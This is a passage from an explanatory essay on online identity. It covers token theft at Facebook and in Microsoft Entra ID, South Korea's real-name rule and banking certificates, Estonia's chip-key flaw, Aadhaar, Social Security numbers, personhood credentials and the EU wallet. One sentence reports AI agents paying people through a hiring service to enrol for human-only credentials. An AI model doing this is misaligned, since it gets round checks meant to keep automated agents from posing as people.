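Sometimes an attacker can get the provider to issue the token. Facebook's "View As" feature let people see how their own profile looked to someone else. From July 2017, a combination of bugs caused a video uploader to appear there by mistake and produce an access token for that other person. In September 2018, attackers who already controlled some accounts used the flaw to take tokens for those accounts' friends, then for friends of friends, until they had about 400,000, which they used to reach about 30 million accounts. They copied names and contact details from roughly 29 million accounts, and for 14 million of those they also saw details such as recent searches or places visited.

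Facebook said it found no sign that the attackers had used the tokens to enter other companies' sites through its login, but they might have been able to. A month earlier, Ghasemisharif and colleagues had published a test of 95 popular sites and apps that accepted Facebook logins. Only two consistently made users log in to Facebook again, so a thief with a stolen Facebook session could have entered the other 93.

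In July 2025 the Dutch researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found a serious flaw in Entra ID, the Microsoft login system that many companies and governments use for their staff. Microsoft's services used an undocumented kind of token to act on a user's behalf, and one older interface didn't check which organisation a token had come from. An attacker could have requested a token in their own test account and used it to pose as an administrator at almost any other organisation. The tokens lasted 24 hours, nobody could revoke them, and reading data with them left no trace in the victim's logs. Microsoft fixed the flaw within days of Mollema's report, disclosed it that September and said it had found no evidence of abuse.

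About a quarter of sites with federated login use a broker, another company that connects them to many identity providers at once, according to figures that Fang and colleagues cite. In 2023, intruders broke into the support system of Okta, a large broker, and found files that contained customers' session cookies. Cloudflare and the password manager 1Password were among the companies affected. Fang and colleagues propose a design that encrypts tokens and personal details so that the broker can pass them on but not read them. The design assumes that the broker follows the rules. A login takes about two seconds with their prototype, compared with half a second with an ordinary broker.

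### Cutting off access

An identity provider can revoke credentials far more effectively than a certificate authority, because it takes part in every login. It can stop issuing tokens for a stolen account. If it loses control of a signing key, it can remove the matching public key from the list that sites consult. After Microsoft did this in June 2023 and cleared stored copies, the intruders who had been forging tokens went back almost immediately to sending phishing emails, which suggests that the forged tokens had stopped working. Facebook logged out about 90 million people in 2018 as a precaution. Website owners were far slower to revoke their certificates after Heartbleed.

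This power mostly stops at the provider's own services. Once the photo shop has signed Maria in, it relies on its own cookie and may not contact Google again for weeks. If a thief got into the shop through her Google account, he may stay signed in there after she changes her Google password. Ghasemisharif and colleagues found that 89.5% of the services they tested gave users no way to end active sessions, and that at 74.7% a victim had no way to recover from the researchers' attacks. A thief could also use the stolen account to register with services the victim hadn't yet joined, and wait for her to join. The researchers proposed "single sign-off", in which one request to the provider would end every linked session. The OpenID Foundation has since published standards that let companies warn each other of such problems, but they help only where both sides have adopted them.

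A provider's ability to disable an account can also lock out its rightful owner. In 2022 the New York Times reported that Google had closed a San Francisco father's account after its software flagged photos of his toddler's infected groin as child abuse. He had taken them because a nurse wanted pictures for a doctor. The police found that no crime had occurred, but Google refused to restore the account. He lost his email and his phone number, which Google supplied, so he couldn't receive the security codes he needed for accounts elsewhere. By contrast, someone whose stolen web certificate stays valid can keep her website running while she sorts out the problem.

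For most people, theft is probably the more common danger, and a provider that couldn't suspend an account within minutes would leave its customers worse off. But the need for speed doesn't justify making a suspension permanent without a proper appeal, especially when the account opens hundreds of others. Taking the provider out of each login, as designers of government wallets intend, protects privacy but makes instant suspension harder. Sites can reduce the harm of a suspension more easily by letting customers add a second login in advance, though a thief can use that login too if the customer neglects it.

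## State-issued identity online: South Korea, Estonia and India

Britain let government departments and citizens choose whether to use GOV.UK Verify, and most did not. South Korea, Estonia and India each made a state-issued identity compulsory, or made ordinary life difficult without one. All three gained the users that Verify lacked, but also the problems of a system that people cannot easily leave.

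### A name and number behind each comment

Every South Korean has a 13-digit resident registration number. In July 2007, after a series of online smear campaigns against private individuals, a new law required large websites to check people's identities before they could post. At first it covered portals with at least 300,000 daily users and news sites with at least 200,000. In 2009 the government lowered the threshold to 100,000 for every kind of site, which raised the number of covered sites from 37 to 153 (Constitutional Court of Korea, 2012). People could still post under a nickname, but the site had to keep a record of their identity until six months after the post came down, so that victims and the police could find them.

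Most sites sent the poster's name and number to a credit-rating agency, which checked whether they matched. A match proved only that the poster knew somebody's name and number.

The best evidence of the rule's effect comes from Cho and Kim's *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors*. On a political forum where people used nicknames, the share of posts containing swear words fell from 5.16% in the 60 days before the law to 3.71% in the 60 days after. Over the same months of the previous year, it had risen from 5.95% to 6.68%. The share barely changed on a newspaper's forum that had always displayed real names.

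That looks like a real effect, but the study covered only two forums, and most large sites were already checking registration numbers at sign-up. Existing members of those sites did not have to do anything new, so they may have been reacting to publicity about prosecutions. The study's two methods also gave conflicting results about who changed. The totals suggest that the most active posters swore less, while tracking individuals suggests that people who had posted only once did. Poynter (2012), citing TechCrunch, reports that a study by the regulator found that malicious comments fell by just 0.9%.

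In July 2011, hackers stole the details of about 35 million users of Nate and Cyworld, a web portal and a social network run by SK Communications (AP's *SKorea* (2011)). South Korea then had about 49 million people. The regulator called it the country's biggest data breach (Yoon (2011)). The company had encrypted the registration numbers and passwords, but residents whose numbers leaked could not get new ones. Within weeks the government said it would scrap the real-name rule (Index on Censorship's *South Korea plans to scrap real name system* (2011)).

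The rule was only partly to blame. Many sites had collected registration numbers before 2007, and the regulator exempted social networks. But the rule prevented the sites it covered from using the simplest way to protect their users, which was to keep no identity records.

The Constitutional Court unanimously struck the rule down on 23 August 2012. It accepted that reducing abuse was a legitimate aim, but found that the police could usually trace offenders by their internet addresses, and that a determined offender could get round the check by using someone else's number. The regulator's research had shown no significant fall in defamatory posts. The rule also discouraged lawful speech, increased the risk of leaks and shut out foreigners and overseas Koreans without registration numbers.

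Users could also move to foreign sites. YouTube avoided the rule in 2009 by turning off uploads for anyone whose country setting was Korea, according to Open Net's *Internet identity verification rule struck down in 2012* (2023). Open Net, a Korean campaign group that grew out of the case, also says investigators had been obtaining posters' identities without a warrant.

In 2022, however, the court voted 5–4 to keep identity checks on message boards run by public institutions, Choi reports in *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System*.

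### Banking through one browser

South Korea's certificates for online banking lasted much longer than its real-name rule. *On the Security of Internet Banking in South Korea* (Kim, Huh and Anderson, 2011) traces them to the 1990s, when the American government allowed only weak encryption in browsers sold abroad. South Korea developed its own cipher, SEED, and in 1999 launched a banking system that used it. Customers got an accredited certificate from a licensed issuer and signed each transfer with the matching private key.

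Browsers did not support SEED, so banks gave customers extra software built on ActiveX, a Microsoft technology that let web pages run programs on a visitor's computer and worked only in Internet Explorer. By September 2009 Koreans had registered 57 million online bank accounts, but they couldn't open them in any other browser. They also came to need the certificates for tax settlements, insurance, applications for new housing and emergency relief payments (Asia Economy's *Goodbye Public Certificate... Year-End Tax Settlement Speeds Up*).

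The system had more security features than most foreign banks used, but it protected the private key poorly. In a 2008 government survey of 849 people, only 1.8% kept their key on a smartcard or similar device. The rest kept it on a hard disk or USB stick, protected by a password, and about 63% used the same or a similar password elsewhere. Two thieves stole 450 million won, about $386,000, from 86 accounts by recording what customers typed. Even if the key was well protected, malicious software could trick a customer into signing the wrong transfer by changing the recipient while still displaying the one she had chosen.

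South Korea's financial regulator, the FSC, dropped the requirement for online card payments but kept it for transfers above 300,000 won. The accredited system ended on 10 December 2020, when six issuers lost their special status (Asia Economy). Banks were already competing to supply replacements (Lee, 2020).

The extra software remained in use after both the law and ActiveX were gone. *Too Much of a Good Thing*, by Yun, Jeong and colleagues, describes its successors, programs that start with the computer and wait for instructions from a bank's web page. Thirteen of the 17 largest banks told customers they had to install them, though two of those let customers log in without them. In a survey of 400 people, 97% had installed such software and 59% did not understand what it did. The researchers found 19 vulnerabilities, including one that let a malicious web page steal keystrokes through a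 program meant to prevent keystroke theft. In 2023 North Korean hackers exploited flaws in this kind of software to reach 61 institutions and more than 10 million computers.

The mandate gave nearly every Korean a signing key and put the same vulnerable programs on nearly every Korean PC. The programs remained after the legal duty ended because banks had already paid for the old design and their customers were used to it.

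### What the Estonian card does

Estonia has issued identity cards with a chip since 2002. The chip holds two private keys, each protected by its own PIN. One is for logging in, and the other makes signatures with the same legal force as handwritten ones. To log in, the holder puts the card in a reader and types a PIN, and the chip signs a random number from the website. The chip is supposed to generate the keys itself and never release them, so a thief normally needs both the card and the PIN, whereas a Korean key file could be copied without its owner noticing.

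Estonian citizens must have a card, but they don't have to use its chip. Of 1.3 million cards, 520,000 were used electronically in the year to spring 2018. People use the chip because it gives them access to so many services. In *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018), the Estonian Information System Authority, the government agency that oversees the system, counts close to 5,000 public and private services that accept the card. In 2017 the only state services unavailable online were marriages, divorces and property sales. Britain's Verify could be used for 19 services in early 2019.

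### The chip flaw of 2017

On 30 August 2017, an international group of researchers told the Estonian authorities that the chips in the country's ID cards, made by the German company Infineon, produced weak RSA keys. An RSA public key is the product of two secret prime numbers, and the chips used a shortcut to find these primes quickly.

The shortcut was dangerous because it left a pattern in the public key. For example, a large random prime divided by 210 (2 × 3 × 5 × 7) can leave any of 48 remainders, but a prime made with the chip's shortcut can leave only the 12 that powers of 65,537 leave. The public key is the product of two such primes, and multiplying two powers of the same number gives another power of it, so the key also leaves one of those 12 remainders. The real chip used the product of the first 126 primes instead of 210, which made the pattern so unmistakable that anyone could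 spot a weak key from the public half alone.

The pattern also left far fewer primes to try, and once an attacker had guessed part of one, a known mathematical method could recover the rest. *Solving the Estonian ID-card Case*, by Cybernetica, an Estonian company that worked on the fix, estimates that breaking a key would take about 140 years on a single processor and about $1,000 worth of electricity. An attacker could split the work among thousands of processors. At that price, an attacker could easily have afforded to break one minister's key, but breaking all 760,000 would have cost about $760 million.

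The authorities couldn't revoke the certificates at once without disrupting, among other things, health systems, tax services, financial transactions and the exchange of documents between government offices (Valtna-Dvořák, 2020, *ROCA Vulnerability and State-Provided Electronic Identification*). Cybernetica estimated that making and distributing new cards would take at least a year.

The chip could also make elliptic-curve keys, which the flaw didn't affect. Engineers wrote an update that switched the cards to these keys, and it was available by 25 October. Cardholders began updating in large numbers on 31 October, and the system struggled with the load. On 3 November the police suspended the certificates of 760,000 cards. Most services would no longer accept the cards, but they remained valid as identity and travel documents.

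To renew a card at home, the holder put it in a reader and ran the update. The chip then generated new keys and received new certificates. About 330,000 people renewed within five weeks (Estonian Information System Authority, *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis*, 2017). By 28 March 2018, 72% of those who had renewed had done so remotely (Estonian Information System Authority, *ID-cards can be renewed until late Saturday night*, 2018). In total, people renewed 494,000 cards, or 95% of those used electronically (Estonian Information System Authority, *The majority of electronically used ID-cards were renewed*, 2018). The authorities revoked the certificates on nearly 300,000 others on 1 April 2018.

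Recovery worked largely because of earlier preparation. Estonia had begun updating certificates remotely in March 2016 (Estonian Information System Authority, *Remote updating of Estonian ID card certificates begins today*, 2016). Many services could already handle elliptic-curve keys because Mobile-ID, a version of the credential on a phone's SIM card, used them. Mobile-ID also gave people another way to log in.

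Suspension could be reversed, so the police could act before everyone had renewed. Suspended cards also stopped working, which gave holders a reason to renew. After Heartbleed, by contrast, website owners who did nothing could carry on as before.

Cards with a known flaw kept working for 65 days, including during an October election in which people could vote online. The authorities know of no misuse, but a signature made with a cracked key would look the same as a genuine one. They had learned of the flaw from researchers rather than from the manufacturer or the official warning channels.

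The authorities later also had to replace nearly 12,500 older cards because the manufacturer had generated their keys outside the chip, so whoever generated a key could have used it without the card or PIN, according to ID.ee's *The PBGB will replace nearly 12,500 ID-cards*. Parsovs (2020) documents further faults in *Estonian Electronic Identity Card*, including one that allowed him to recover a full private key. He thinks such incidents recur because Estonia doesn't investigate them enough, the University of Tartu reports. Criminals mostly use the easier method of tricking people into approving logins on their phones.

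### Aadhaar, from identity number to entry requirement

India began issuing Aadhaar numbers in September 2010. Many poor Indians had no identity document, and welfare lists contained invented people and duplicates. At enrolment, a clerk records a person's name, address, date of birth and sex, along with a photograph, ten fingerprints and scans of both irises. A central system compares the fingerprints and irises with those of everyone already enrolled, and issues a random 12-digit number if it finds no match. World, a private company, later used the same kind of check with iris scans alone.

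This makes Aadhaar one of the few large systems designed to show that a person has not been counted before, but it doesn't hide who that person is. A shop or bank can send the person's number and fingerprint to the central database, which returns a yes or no, or the person's details if the shop or bank is entitled to them.

Enrolment was voluntary in principle, and in 2013 the Supreme Court ordered that nobody should suffer for lacking a number. But state agencies kept asking for it, and enrolment passed one billion in April 2016. A law that year let the government require the number for subsidies and benefits. In 2017 the government told people to link it to their tax records, bank accounts and phone numbers, and said unlinked bank accounts would stop working.

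In September 2018 India's Supreme Court upheld the Aadhaar requirement for welfare and tax by four votes to one, but struck it down for bank accounts and phones. In 2019 Parliament again allowed banks and phone companies to use Aadhaar, with the customer's consent. By then most customers had linked their accounts.

### When a fingerprint does not match

Fingerprint checks can fail when manual work has worn down a person's fingerprints or the reader has no working internet connection. DiResta mentions reports that such failures have kept eligible Indians from getting food rations. The government's Economic Survey for 2016–17 cited failure rates of 49% in Jharkhand and 37% in Rajasthan, but only 6% in Gujarat. In 2018 the agency that runs Aadhaar told the Supreme Court that about 12% of authentications for government services failed.

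The agency replied that a failed authentication was not a refusal of benefits, because people could try another finger, use an iris scan or a code sent to their phone, or have an official make an exception. If each attempt failed 12% of the time and the failures were independent, three attempts would all fail only about 0.2% of the time. But a labourer with worn fingerprints will fail repeatedly, and a village shop may have no iris scanner. About 800 million people are entitled to subsidised grain, so excluding even 1% of them would affect 8 million.

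The strongest evidence on exclusion comes from a randomised experiment by the economists Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar. It covered 15 million ration recipients in Jharkhand, where some areas introduced fingerprint checks earlier than others. The checks did not reduce the amount of grain that went missing. The average recipient got about as much as before, but the roughly one quarter of recipients who had not previously registered an Aadhaar number with the ration system lost about 10% of their benefits.

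Fingerprint checks did little to stop theft because shopkeepers often stole by giving genuine customers less than their share, and a matching fingerprint doesn't show how much rice a customer took home. Later, the state used the electronic sales records to cut deliveries to shops that should still have had stock. Theft fell sharply, but so did the amount recipients received.

The government also says it has saved a lot of money by removing fake and duplicate names from welfare lists. Some of that saving is real, but real people can be removed too. In September 2017 Santoshi Kumari, an 11-year-old girl in Jharkhand, died after officials cancelled her family's ration card because it was not linked to Aadhaar. Her mother said she had starved, while the state said she had died of malaria.

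A fingerprint is also harder to replace than a key. In some frauds, criminals copied prints from land records and used them to withdraw money from the owners' bank accounts. Holders can lock their biometric data so that nobody can use it to authenticate. Information in the central database can also leak without the database itself failing. In January 2018 a reporter for The Tribune, an Indian newspaper, paid 500 rupees for access that let her look up people's names, addresses and photographs by ID number. The agency said that the biometric data was safe, and its police complaint named the reporter.

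### How the Social Security number spread

When almost everyone has an identity number, other organisations that need one find it convenient to use the same number. The United States has the longest record of this.

| Year | Step |
| --- | --- |
| 1936 | The government starts issuing Social Security numbers, to record workers' earnings for their pensions |
| 1943 | President Roosevelt orders federal agencies to use the number in any new system of accounts for individuals |
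| 1962 | The tax authority adopts it as the taxpayer's number |
| 1969 | The armed forces begin to replace service numbers with it |
| 1970 | Congress requires banks to record customers' numbers |
| 1976 | Congress lets states use it for taxes, welfare and driving licences |
| 1986 | Congress requires parents to give a number for children aged five or over whom they claim on their tax returns |

From 1946 to 1972, US Social Security cards carried a notice that they were not for identification. New uses for the numbers were easy to add because the numbers already existed, and each use gave people another reason to have one. Some uses brought large benefits. When parents had to supply their children's numbers on tax returns, they claimed about seven million fewer dependants the next year.

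The US Social Security number was never meant to be secret. In 1938 a wallet manufacturer put a sample card in its wallets, printed with the real number of a secretary, Hilda Whitcher. More than 40,000 people gave it as their own, including 5,755 who were using it in 1943. The government cancelled the number and gave Whitcher a new one, but 12 people were still using the old one in 1977.

Companies later made a more serious mistake by treating knowledge of the number as proof of identity. Dozens of organisations kept a person's number on file as an identifier, yet it was also supposed to be secret, like a password. When hackers broke into the credit-reporting company Equifax in 2017, they took the details of about 147 million people, including Social Security numbers for most of them. Victims could not easily replace their numbers as they would a password, because the government issues new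 ones only in limited circumstances.

Legal limits have usually arrived after an identity number was already in wide use. The US Privacy Act of 1974 barred public agencies from refusing services to people who withheld their Social Security numbers, but it exempted existing systems and did not cover private companies. South Korea went further after its breaches, banning organisations in August 2014 from collecting resident registration numbers without a specific legal basis. In 2017, almost six years after the theft of Nate and Cyworld users' data, it began allowing victims of leaks to apply for new numbers.

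## Personhood credentials built on government documents

South Korea, Estonia and India can each tell their residents apart, but residents who use a government credential online usually reveal their identity. In 2024, Adler and colleagues proposed a way for services to count people without identifying them. This method could build on the same passports and national registers.

Under one definition, a personhood credential is limited to one per person per issuer. It is also unlinkable, so the holder has a different pseudonym at each service.

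The issuer could be a government, a charity or a company. A state might offer a credential to everyone with a tax number, and a private issuer might rely on passports. To limit each person to one credential, the issuer only has to record which passports have already been used to enroll, without recording which credential each person received.

Adler and colleagues want several issuers, because a sole issuer could shut a person out of every service that requires a credential. The drawback is a looser limit on accounts per person. If a forum accepts credentials from five issuers, a determined cheat can open five accounts, though that is still far fewer than he can open today with cheap text-message codes.

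### Two things AI was not supposed to manage

The proposal assumes that AI can't pass as a person offline and can't break modern cryptography.

Machines can't yet impersonate a passport holder in person, but this protects an issuer only if people enrol in person. Adler and colleagues don't require that. They would also accept a passport as evidence that its holder once went through an in-person check. A phone can read the signed data on a passport's chip, which shows that the passport is genuine, but the issuer then has only a video to show that the applicant is its owner. That is weak evidence, as the fake video call at Arup showed.

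AI agents can also pay people to turn up and enrol. DiResta describes agents that already hire people for physical tasks through a service called RentAHuman. Each hired person can enrol only once with each issuer, so false accounts are possible but expensive.

The assumption about cryptography looks weaker than it did in 2024. Identity wallets, the phone apps that hold official credentials, rely on secure chips. Bormann and Lehmann (2026), in *Enabling Anonymous Credentials for Digital Identity Wallets*, say that these chips support only one kind of signature, ECDSA on the P-256 curve. Google has just decided that Chrome will stop trusting certificate authority keys of that type because of emerging attacks. This doesn't show that anyone can forge a wallet credential. However, certificate authorities can switch to another kind of key, while wallet users may need new phones to do so.

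An attacker may not need to break the mathematics, since Estonia's flawed chips and eMudhra's guessable keys were both failures of implementation. An attacker who could sign as the issuer of personhood credentials could create a million imaginary people, and nobody could pick them out because the credentials can't be traced from one use to the next.

### One secret, a different tag for each service

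*A Brief Note on Cryptographic Pseudonyms for Anonymous Credentials* (Mayrhofer, Lehmann and shelat, 2025) describes how a government credential could produce a separate pseudonym for each service. If Maria enrolled with her government and then joined a forum, her credential could produce one pseudonym for the forum and a different one for any other service she joined.

1. Her phone picks a long random number, s, and keeps it secret.
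2. The phone hashes s together with another random number. The result commits her to s without revealing it.
3. The government checks her passport, makes sure that she hasn't enrolled before, and signs the result. This signed statement is her credential.
4. When she joins the forum, her phone computes a tag, H(s, forum), which is a hash of her secret and the forum's web address.
5. The phone sends the tag with a zero-knowledge proof that the government signed a commitment to some secret, and that the tag comes from that secret and the forum's address.
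6. The forum checks the proof and looks for the tag in its records. If the tag is new, she gets an account. If it is already there, she can't open another.

Mayrhofer and colleagues also describe a version of the tag that uses powers instead of a hash. In an example with small numbers, the forum's number is 2 and a review site's number is 3. Each site's tag is the remainder when its number, raised to the power s, is divided by 23.

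| | Forum (2) | Review site (3) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maria, s = 7 | 2<sup>7</sup> = 128, tag 13 | 3<sup>7</sup> = 2,187, tag 2 |
| Ben, s = 4 | 2<sup>4</sup> = 16, tag 16 | 3<sup>4</sup> = 81, tag 12 |

If Maria tries to open a second account at the forum, her phone can only produce 13 again, because the proof fails for any other number. The only number the review site has received from her is 2. If the two sites compare records, they can't tell whether the forum's 13 belongs with the review site's 2 or its 12 unless they try every possible s. They could do that with numbers this small, so a real secret has far more possible values than anyone could try.

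This is also why s can't be a passport number. A nine-digit number has only a billion possible values, so a site could hash each one with its own address until it found Maria's tag. The government mustn't know s either, or it could compute her tag at every service and ask each one which account has that tag.

The phone has to confirm which site is requesting a tag, for example by checking the site's web certificate. Otherwise, a dishonest review site could request the tag that Maria uses at the forum.

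To allow three accounts per person, a service can have the phone add a counter to the hash and prove that the counter is between 1 and 3 without revealing its value. If the phone added a date instead, the service could recognise a person for a week but not afterwards.

The scheme limits accounts per secret, so the issuer has to ensure that each person has only one secret. Mayrhofer and colleagues point out that somebody with k signed secrets can open k times as many accounts.

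### When a secret is stolen, sold or lost

If a thief copies Maria's secret and credential, he can join any service that she hasn't joined yet, and the government can't notice because the design hides every use of the credential from it. He can also compute her tag for any site, so if he gets the site's records, he can find out which existing accounts are hers.

Designers want to make credentials harder to copy by tying each one to a key that never leaves the phone's secure chip. This stops mass copying, but a holder can still sell the phone, or keep it and approve a buyer's requests for a fee.

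Issuers have three main ways to limit the damage. The simplest is to make credentials expire, as web certificates do. Renewal has to keep the same secret, because if Maria received a new one every 30 days, she would also get a new tag at the forum each time and could open twelve accounts a year.

The issuer can also make holders enrol again, with a passport or a face check, before it renews a credential. Adler and colleagues think that it is difficult to re-check people without harming their privacy, and that some issuers may find it easier to give credentials short lifetimes.

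A revocation list can work without exposing anyone's activity. The issuer puts a serial number in each credential, records whose it is, and publishes the revoked numbers in order. Suppose the list is 12, 40, 77 and Maria's number is 55. The issuer signs each pair of adjacent numbers on the list, and Maria's phone proves that her number lies between the two numbers in a signed pair without revealing her number or the pair. If she reports a theft, the issuer adds 55 to the list and the thief can no longer produce the proof. The issuer knows that 55 is Maria's, but it never learns where anyone used it. Services must require proofs based on a recent list, so her phone needs an up-to-date copy.

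| | A thief has copied the secret | The holder is selling access | A service has banned the holder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expiry with the same secret | He can use it until it expires | The buyer needs a renewed credential each time | The ban holds |
| Enrolling again in person | He fails the next check | The seller has to attend every check | The ban holds if the secret stays the same |
| Private revocation list | The theft stops mattering once she reports it | No effect, since the seller won't report it | No effect |

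None of these methods lets a service get a bad credential revoked. If the forum catches a buyer posting spam, it can ban tag 13, but it can't tell the issuer whose credential that is, and the review site can't use the tag to recognize the same buyer. Any method that let them match tags would also let them track honest holders.

A lost phone is harder to deal with than a stolen secret. If the phone held the only copy of s, the issuer has to give Maria a new secret or lock her out permanently. A new secret produces new tags, so she loses her old accounts. It also lets a spammer claim to have lost his phone and return to every forum that banned him. The issuer could avoid both problems by keeping a copy of everyone's secret, but then it could trace them all.

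Mayrhofer and colleagues suggest encrypted backups like the ones phones already make, though most can be restored only to a phone on the same platform. A secret that can move to a new phone is also easier to sell, and somebody could force Maria to export it. Porcelli (2026), in *Clear Human Web*, points to a design called SyRA, which derives a person's pseudonyms from an identity she already has, so she can't get a second set. But anyone able to rebuild the secret from her identity could trace her.

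An issuer could limit how often each person gets a new secret. If the limit were one a year, a banned spammer could return once a year. That would be a serious flaw in an online election, but most forums could tolerate it, since spammers currently return as often as they like.

### The European wallet

The European Digital Identity Wallet is an ambitious attempt to put government credentials on phones. A 2024 EU regulation requires every member state to offer a free wallet by 24 December 2026, in which people can keep identity data and documents such as a driving licence. Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported in September that 24 of the 27 countries would miss the deadline. Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) quotes a Latvian official who says that practically no country will be on time and that the European Commission is still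 working on the certification requirements.

The wallet already has part of what a personhood credential needs. Each member state must give every user a set of identity data that is unique within that country. According to a Commission discussion paper cited by Porcelli, possession of this data is enough to indicate a human user, as long as something limits its reuse. But the wallet can't yet produce a separate, unlinkable tag for each site.

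The regulation requires more privacy than the technical design delivers. It bars anyone from obtaining data that lets them track or link a user's transactions, and it requires the wallet to support unlinkability. But the wallet's technical framework uses ordinary digital signatures. Each signature is a long number that serves as a unique identifier, so two sites that receive the same one can tell that they have the same visitor.

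The current remedy is to issue credentials in batches. Maria's wallet might fetch thirty copies, each with a different key and signature, and show each copy once. Sites can't match the copies, but the issuer could keep a record of the signatures and identify Maria if a site sent it one. Flamini, Lehmann and Zacharakis (2026), in *Anonymous Credentials for the EUDI Wallet*, argue that only anonymous credentials, which rely on zero-knowledge proofs, can prevent this, and that the law's goals can't be met with the technology the technical framework insists on. Digital rights groups also warn that the safeguards aren't ready and that the wallet could make Europeans easier to track, according to Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026).

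Bormann and Lehmann give two reasons why the wallet doesn't use anonymous credentials yet. Identity documents must use cryptography from an approved EU list, which doesn't include anonymous credentials, and phones' secure chips support only P-256 signatures. Flamini and colleagues add that planners focused on uses like opening a bank account, where the bank has to know the customer's name anyway.

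The hardware problem now has solutions. Flamini and colleagues roughly estimate that a phone could prove possession of a P-256 key in zero knowledge in about 0.4 seconds. The proof would be about 300 kB if governments kept their present signatures, or 1.5 kB if they switched to BBS, a signature method that suits such proofs. Planners are considering both approaches for the wallet's second version, and ETSI, a European standards body, is working on the standards. The proofs would normally reveal which country issued the credential, but the same researchers have a method that hides the issuer among up to 64. Moro (2026), however, sees limited intent to adopt anonymous credentials, even in a system Europe is building from scratch.

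Websites must also register before they may ask a wallet for identity data, under rules that apply from 24 December. Porcelli proposes that one registered issuer should check people's wallets and give each phone a limited number of tokens, which the issuer signs without seeing them. The phone would use one token at each site, and the site would learn only that some person obtained it. Sites would not need to register, but because a token carries no tag, they couldn't recognise a returning visitor or enforce a ban. The limit per person would hold only once wallets restricted each person to one pseudonym at the issuer.

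Sites might have their own reasons to accept a proper tag. Porcelli notes that Meta estimates about 10% of its monthly active users are duplicates and about 4% are false accounts, so the company can't say how many people it reaches. Mayrhofer and colleagues also think wallets could help people recover accounts after losing a password, which would save sites work. Account recovery may be the better selling point, because a site can benefit from it even if few of its users have a wallet.

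### Proofs of age

Governments have moved faster on proofs of age. With the EU's age verification app, a provider checks a person's age once and issues a batch of signed statements that she is over a certain age. Her phone can show each one to a site, which doesn't have to register. In April 2026, the Commission urged member states to make the app available by the end of the year. The preferred version in the technical specification uses zero-knowledge proofs, because with the plain version the provider has seen every statement it issued. Flamini and colleagues also think anonymous credentials should start with age proofs, which need more privacy and less security than a bank account.

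An age proof doesn't limit how many accounts one person can open, so the man with forty-one accounts could use it for all of them. The app may also be easier to fool than its designers hoped. *Επαλήθευση ηλικίας στην ΕΕ* (Amprazis, 2026) reports a security researcher's claim that he bypassed it twice. Bypassing an age check can let a child into a site meant for adults, but a similar fault in a personhood credential could let one person sign up a thousand times.

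Commercial checks that ask for documents directly carry a different risk. Techdirt's *Hackers Expose The Massive Surveillance Stack Hiding Inside Your “Age Verification” Check* (2026) argues that mandatory checks create central stores of biometric data that criminals will inevitably breach. The market is already concentrated. Porcelli cites a study of American states that require age checks, in which one provider served more than 60% of the sites that ran them. The provider often collected face photographs, identity documents and the name of the site each person was visiting.

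### Human does not mean honest

A personhood credential does not show its holder's intentions. People ran scams long before AI, and a scammer's valid credential looks the same as an honest person's. Harmless users can also depend on AI. Adler and colleagues imagine Bob, who lost the ability to speak fluently and now makes calls with an AI version of his own voice. Companies that screen calls for AI voices keep rejecting him.

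Supporters argue that a personhood credential limits how much harm one person can do. A dating-site swindler with one profile reaches fewer victims than one with five hundred, and if the site bans him, he can't open a new account the next day. This helps against spam, fake reviews and fake public comments, where the harm comes from volume. In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission received nearly 18 million fake comments on its net neutrality rules. But a credential would not prevent a fraud like the one at Arup, which needed only one convincing call. A site that labels credential holders "trusted" would therefore mislead its users, and "one account per person" would be a more accurate label.

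### What an issuer could do

If many services require a credential, its issuer can exclude people from all of them. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that a hostile government could withhold credentials from its critics. An issuer could also create credentials for people who don't exist. Google caught Symantec issuing an unauthorized certificate for a Google site by finding it in public logs, but fake personhood credentials couldn't be found this way because they carry no names to search for.

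Publishing the number of credentials would help people detect excess ones. In one design that Adler and colleagues sketch, the issuer keeps a list of public keys, one for each holder, and holders prove that their key is on it. If the list were public, anybody could count the entries. Five million keys in a country of 1.3 million people would look suspicious, but nobody would notice an extra 20,000.

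Private issuers also have a commercial reason to enrol people carelessly. DiResta says the founder of Humanity Protocol, which issues such credentials, admitted in leaked audio from 2025 that the company had verified only about one million of its roughly nine million "Human IDs". She worries about a "personhood oligopoly", in which a few issuers control access to economic and civic life. She argues that governments have built up procedures and accountability over decades, while a private issuer may owe its users only what its terms of service promise.

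The usual safeguards are several issuers, independent audits and minimal data storage. Several issuers help if services accept all of them. But each extra issuer lets a cheat open more accounts, so services that want an accurate count of people have a reason to accept only one or two.

### From optional to compulsory

The Social Security number and Aadhaar both took on broader roles over time, and a personhood credential could also spread, even without a law requiring it. Adler and colleagues cite economic models in which honest people gain by disclosing something, so silence starts to look suspicious. They apply this to AI agents, but the same reasoning applies to people. If most members of a forum show that they are human, the others will look like bots. About 850 million people have no official identity document, and refugees in particular may struggle to get a credential that depends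 on one.

In the EU, the pressure is already coming from legislation, although the Latvian official describes the wallet as optional. In September 2026 the Commission proposed a ban on social media for children under 13, with parent-supervised accounts until 15, which it would enforce through its age verification app (Slashdot, *To Enforce Its Proposed Social Media Ban for 450 Million Pre-Teens*, 2026, quoting Reuters). To keep children out, platforms would have to check adults' ages too.

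Americans seem more willing to support age-verification rules for social media than to use personhood credentials there. In November 2025, DiResta and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre, asked Americans where they would use such a credential. More than 75% said they would use one for financial or medical services, but only about 25% for social media. DiResta reported these figures before the survey's release and did not give its sample size or exact questions. In a Pew Research Center (2026) survey of 9,750 American adults, 78% said social media companies should require people to verify their age. The two questions differ, and some Pew respondents were probably thinking of children. Still, many people may support a requirement that would push them to use a credential they wouldn't have chosen.

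DiResta would let people use much of the internet without proving anything, and would give them several ways to prove they are human where proof is necessary. Adler and colleagues suggest that services require the credential for extra features but not for basic access. These are sensible rules, but a service that finds the credential convenient has little reason to follow them voluntarily. Legal limits on the Social Security number came only after it was in wide use. Limits on who may demand a personhood credential would be much easier to pass before most people have one.

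## World ID: one credential per person from an iris scan

World ID identifies people by their irises, so unlike a government credential, it can count people whom no government has documented. Tools for Humanity, a company that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded, makes the Orb, a football-sized sphere with a camera that photographs a person's face and irises. If the irises match none on file, the person receives a World ID, a credential on their phone which shows that they are a human not yet counted. The project launched in July 2023 as Worldcoin and is now called World.

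### What happens at the Orb

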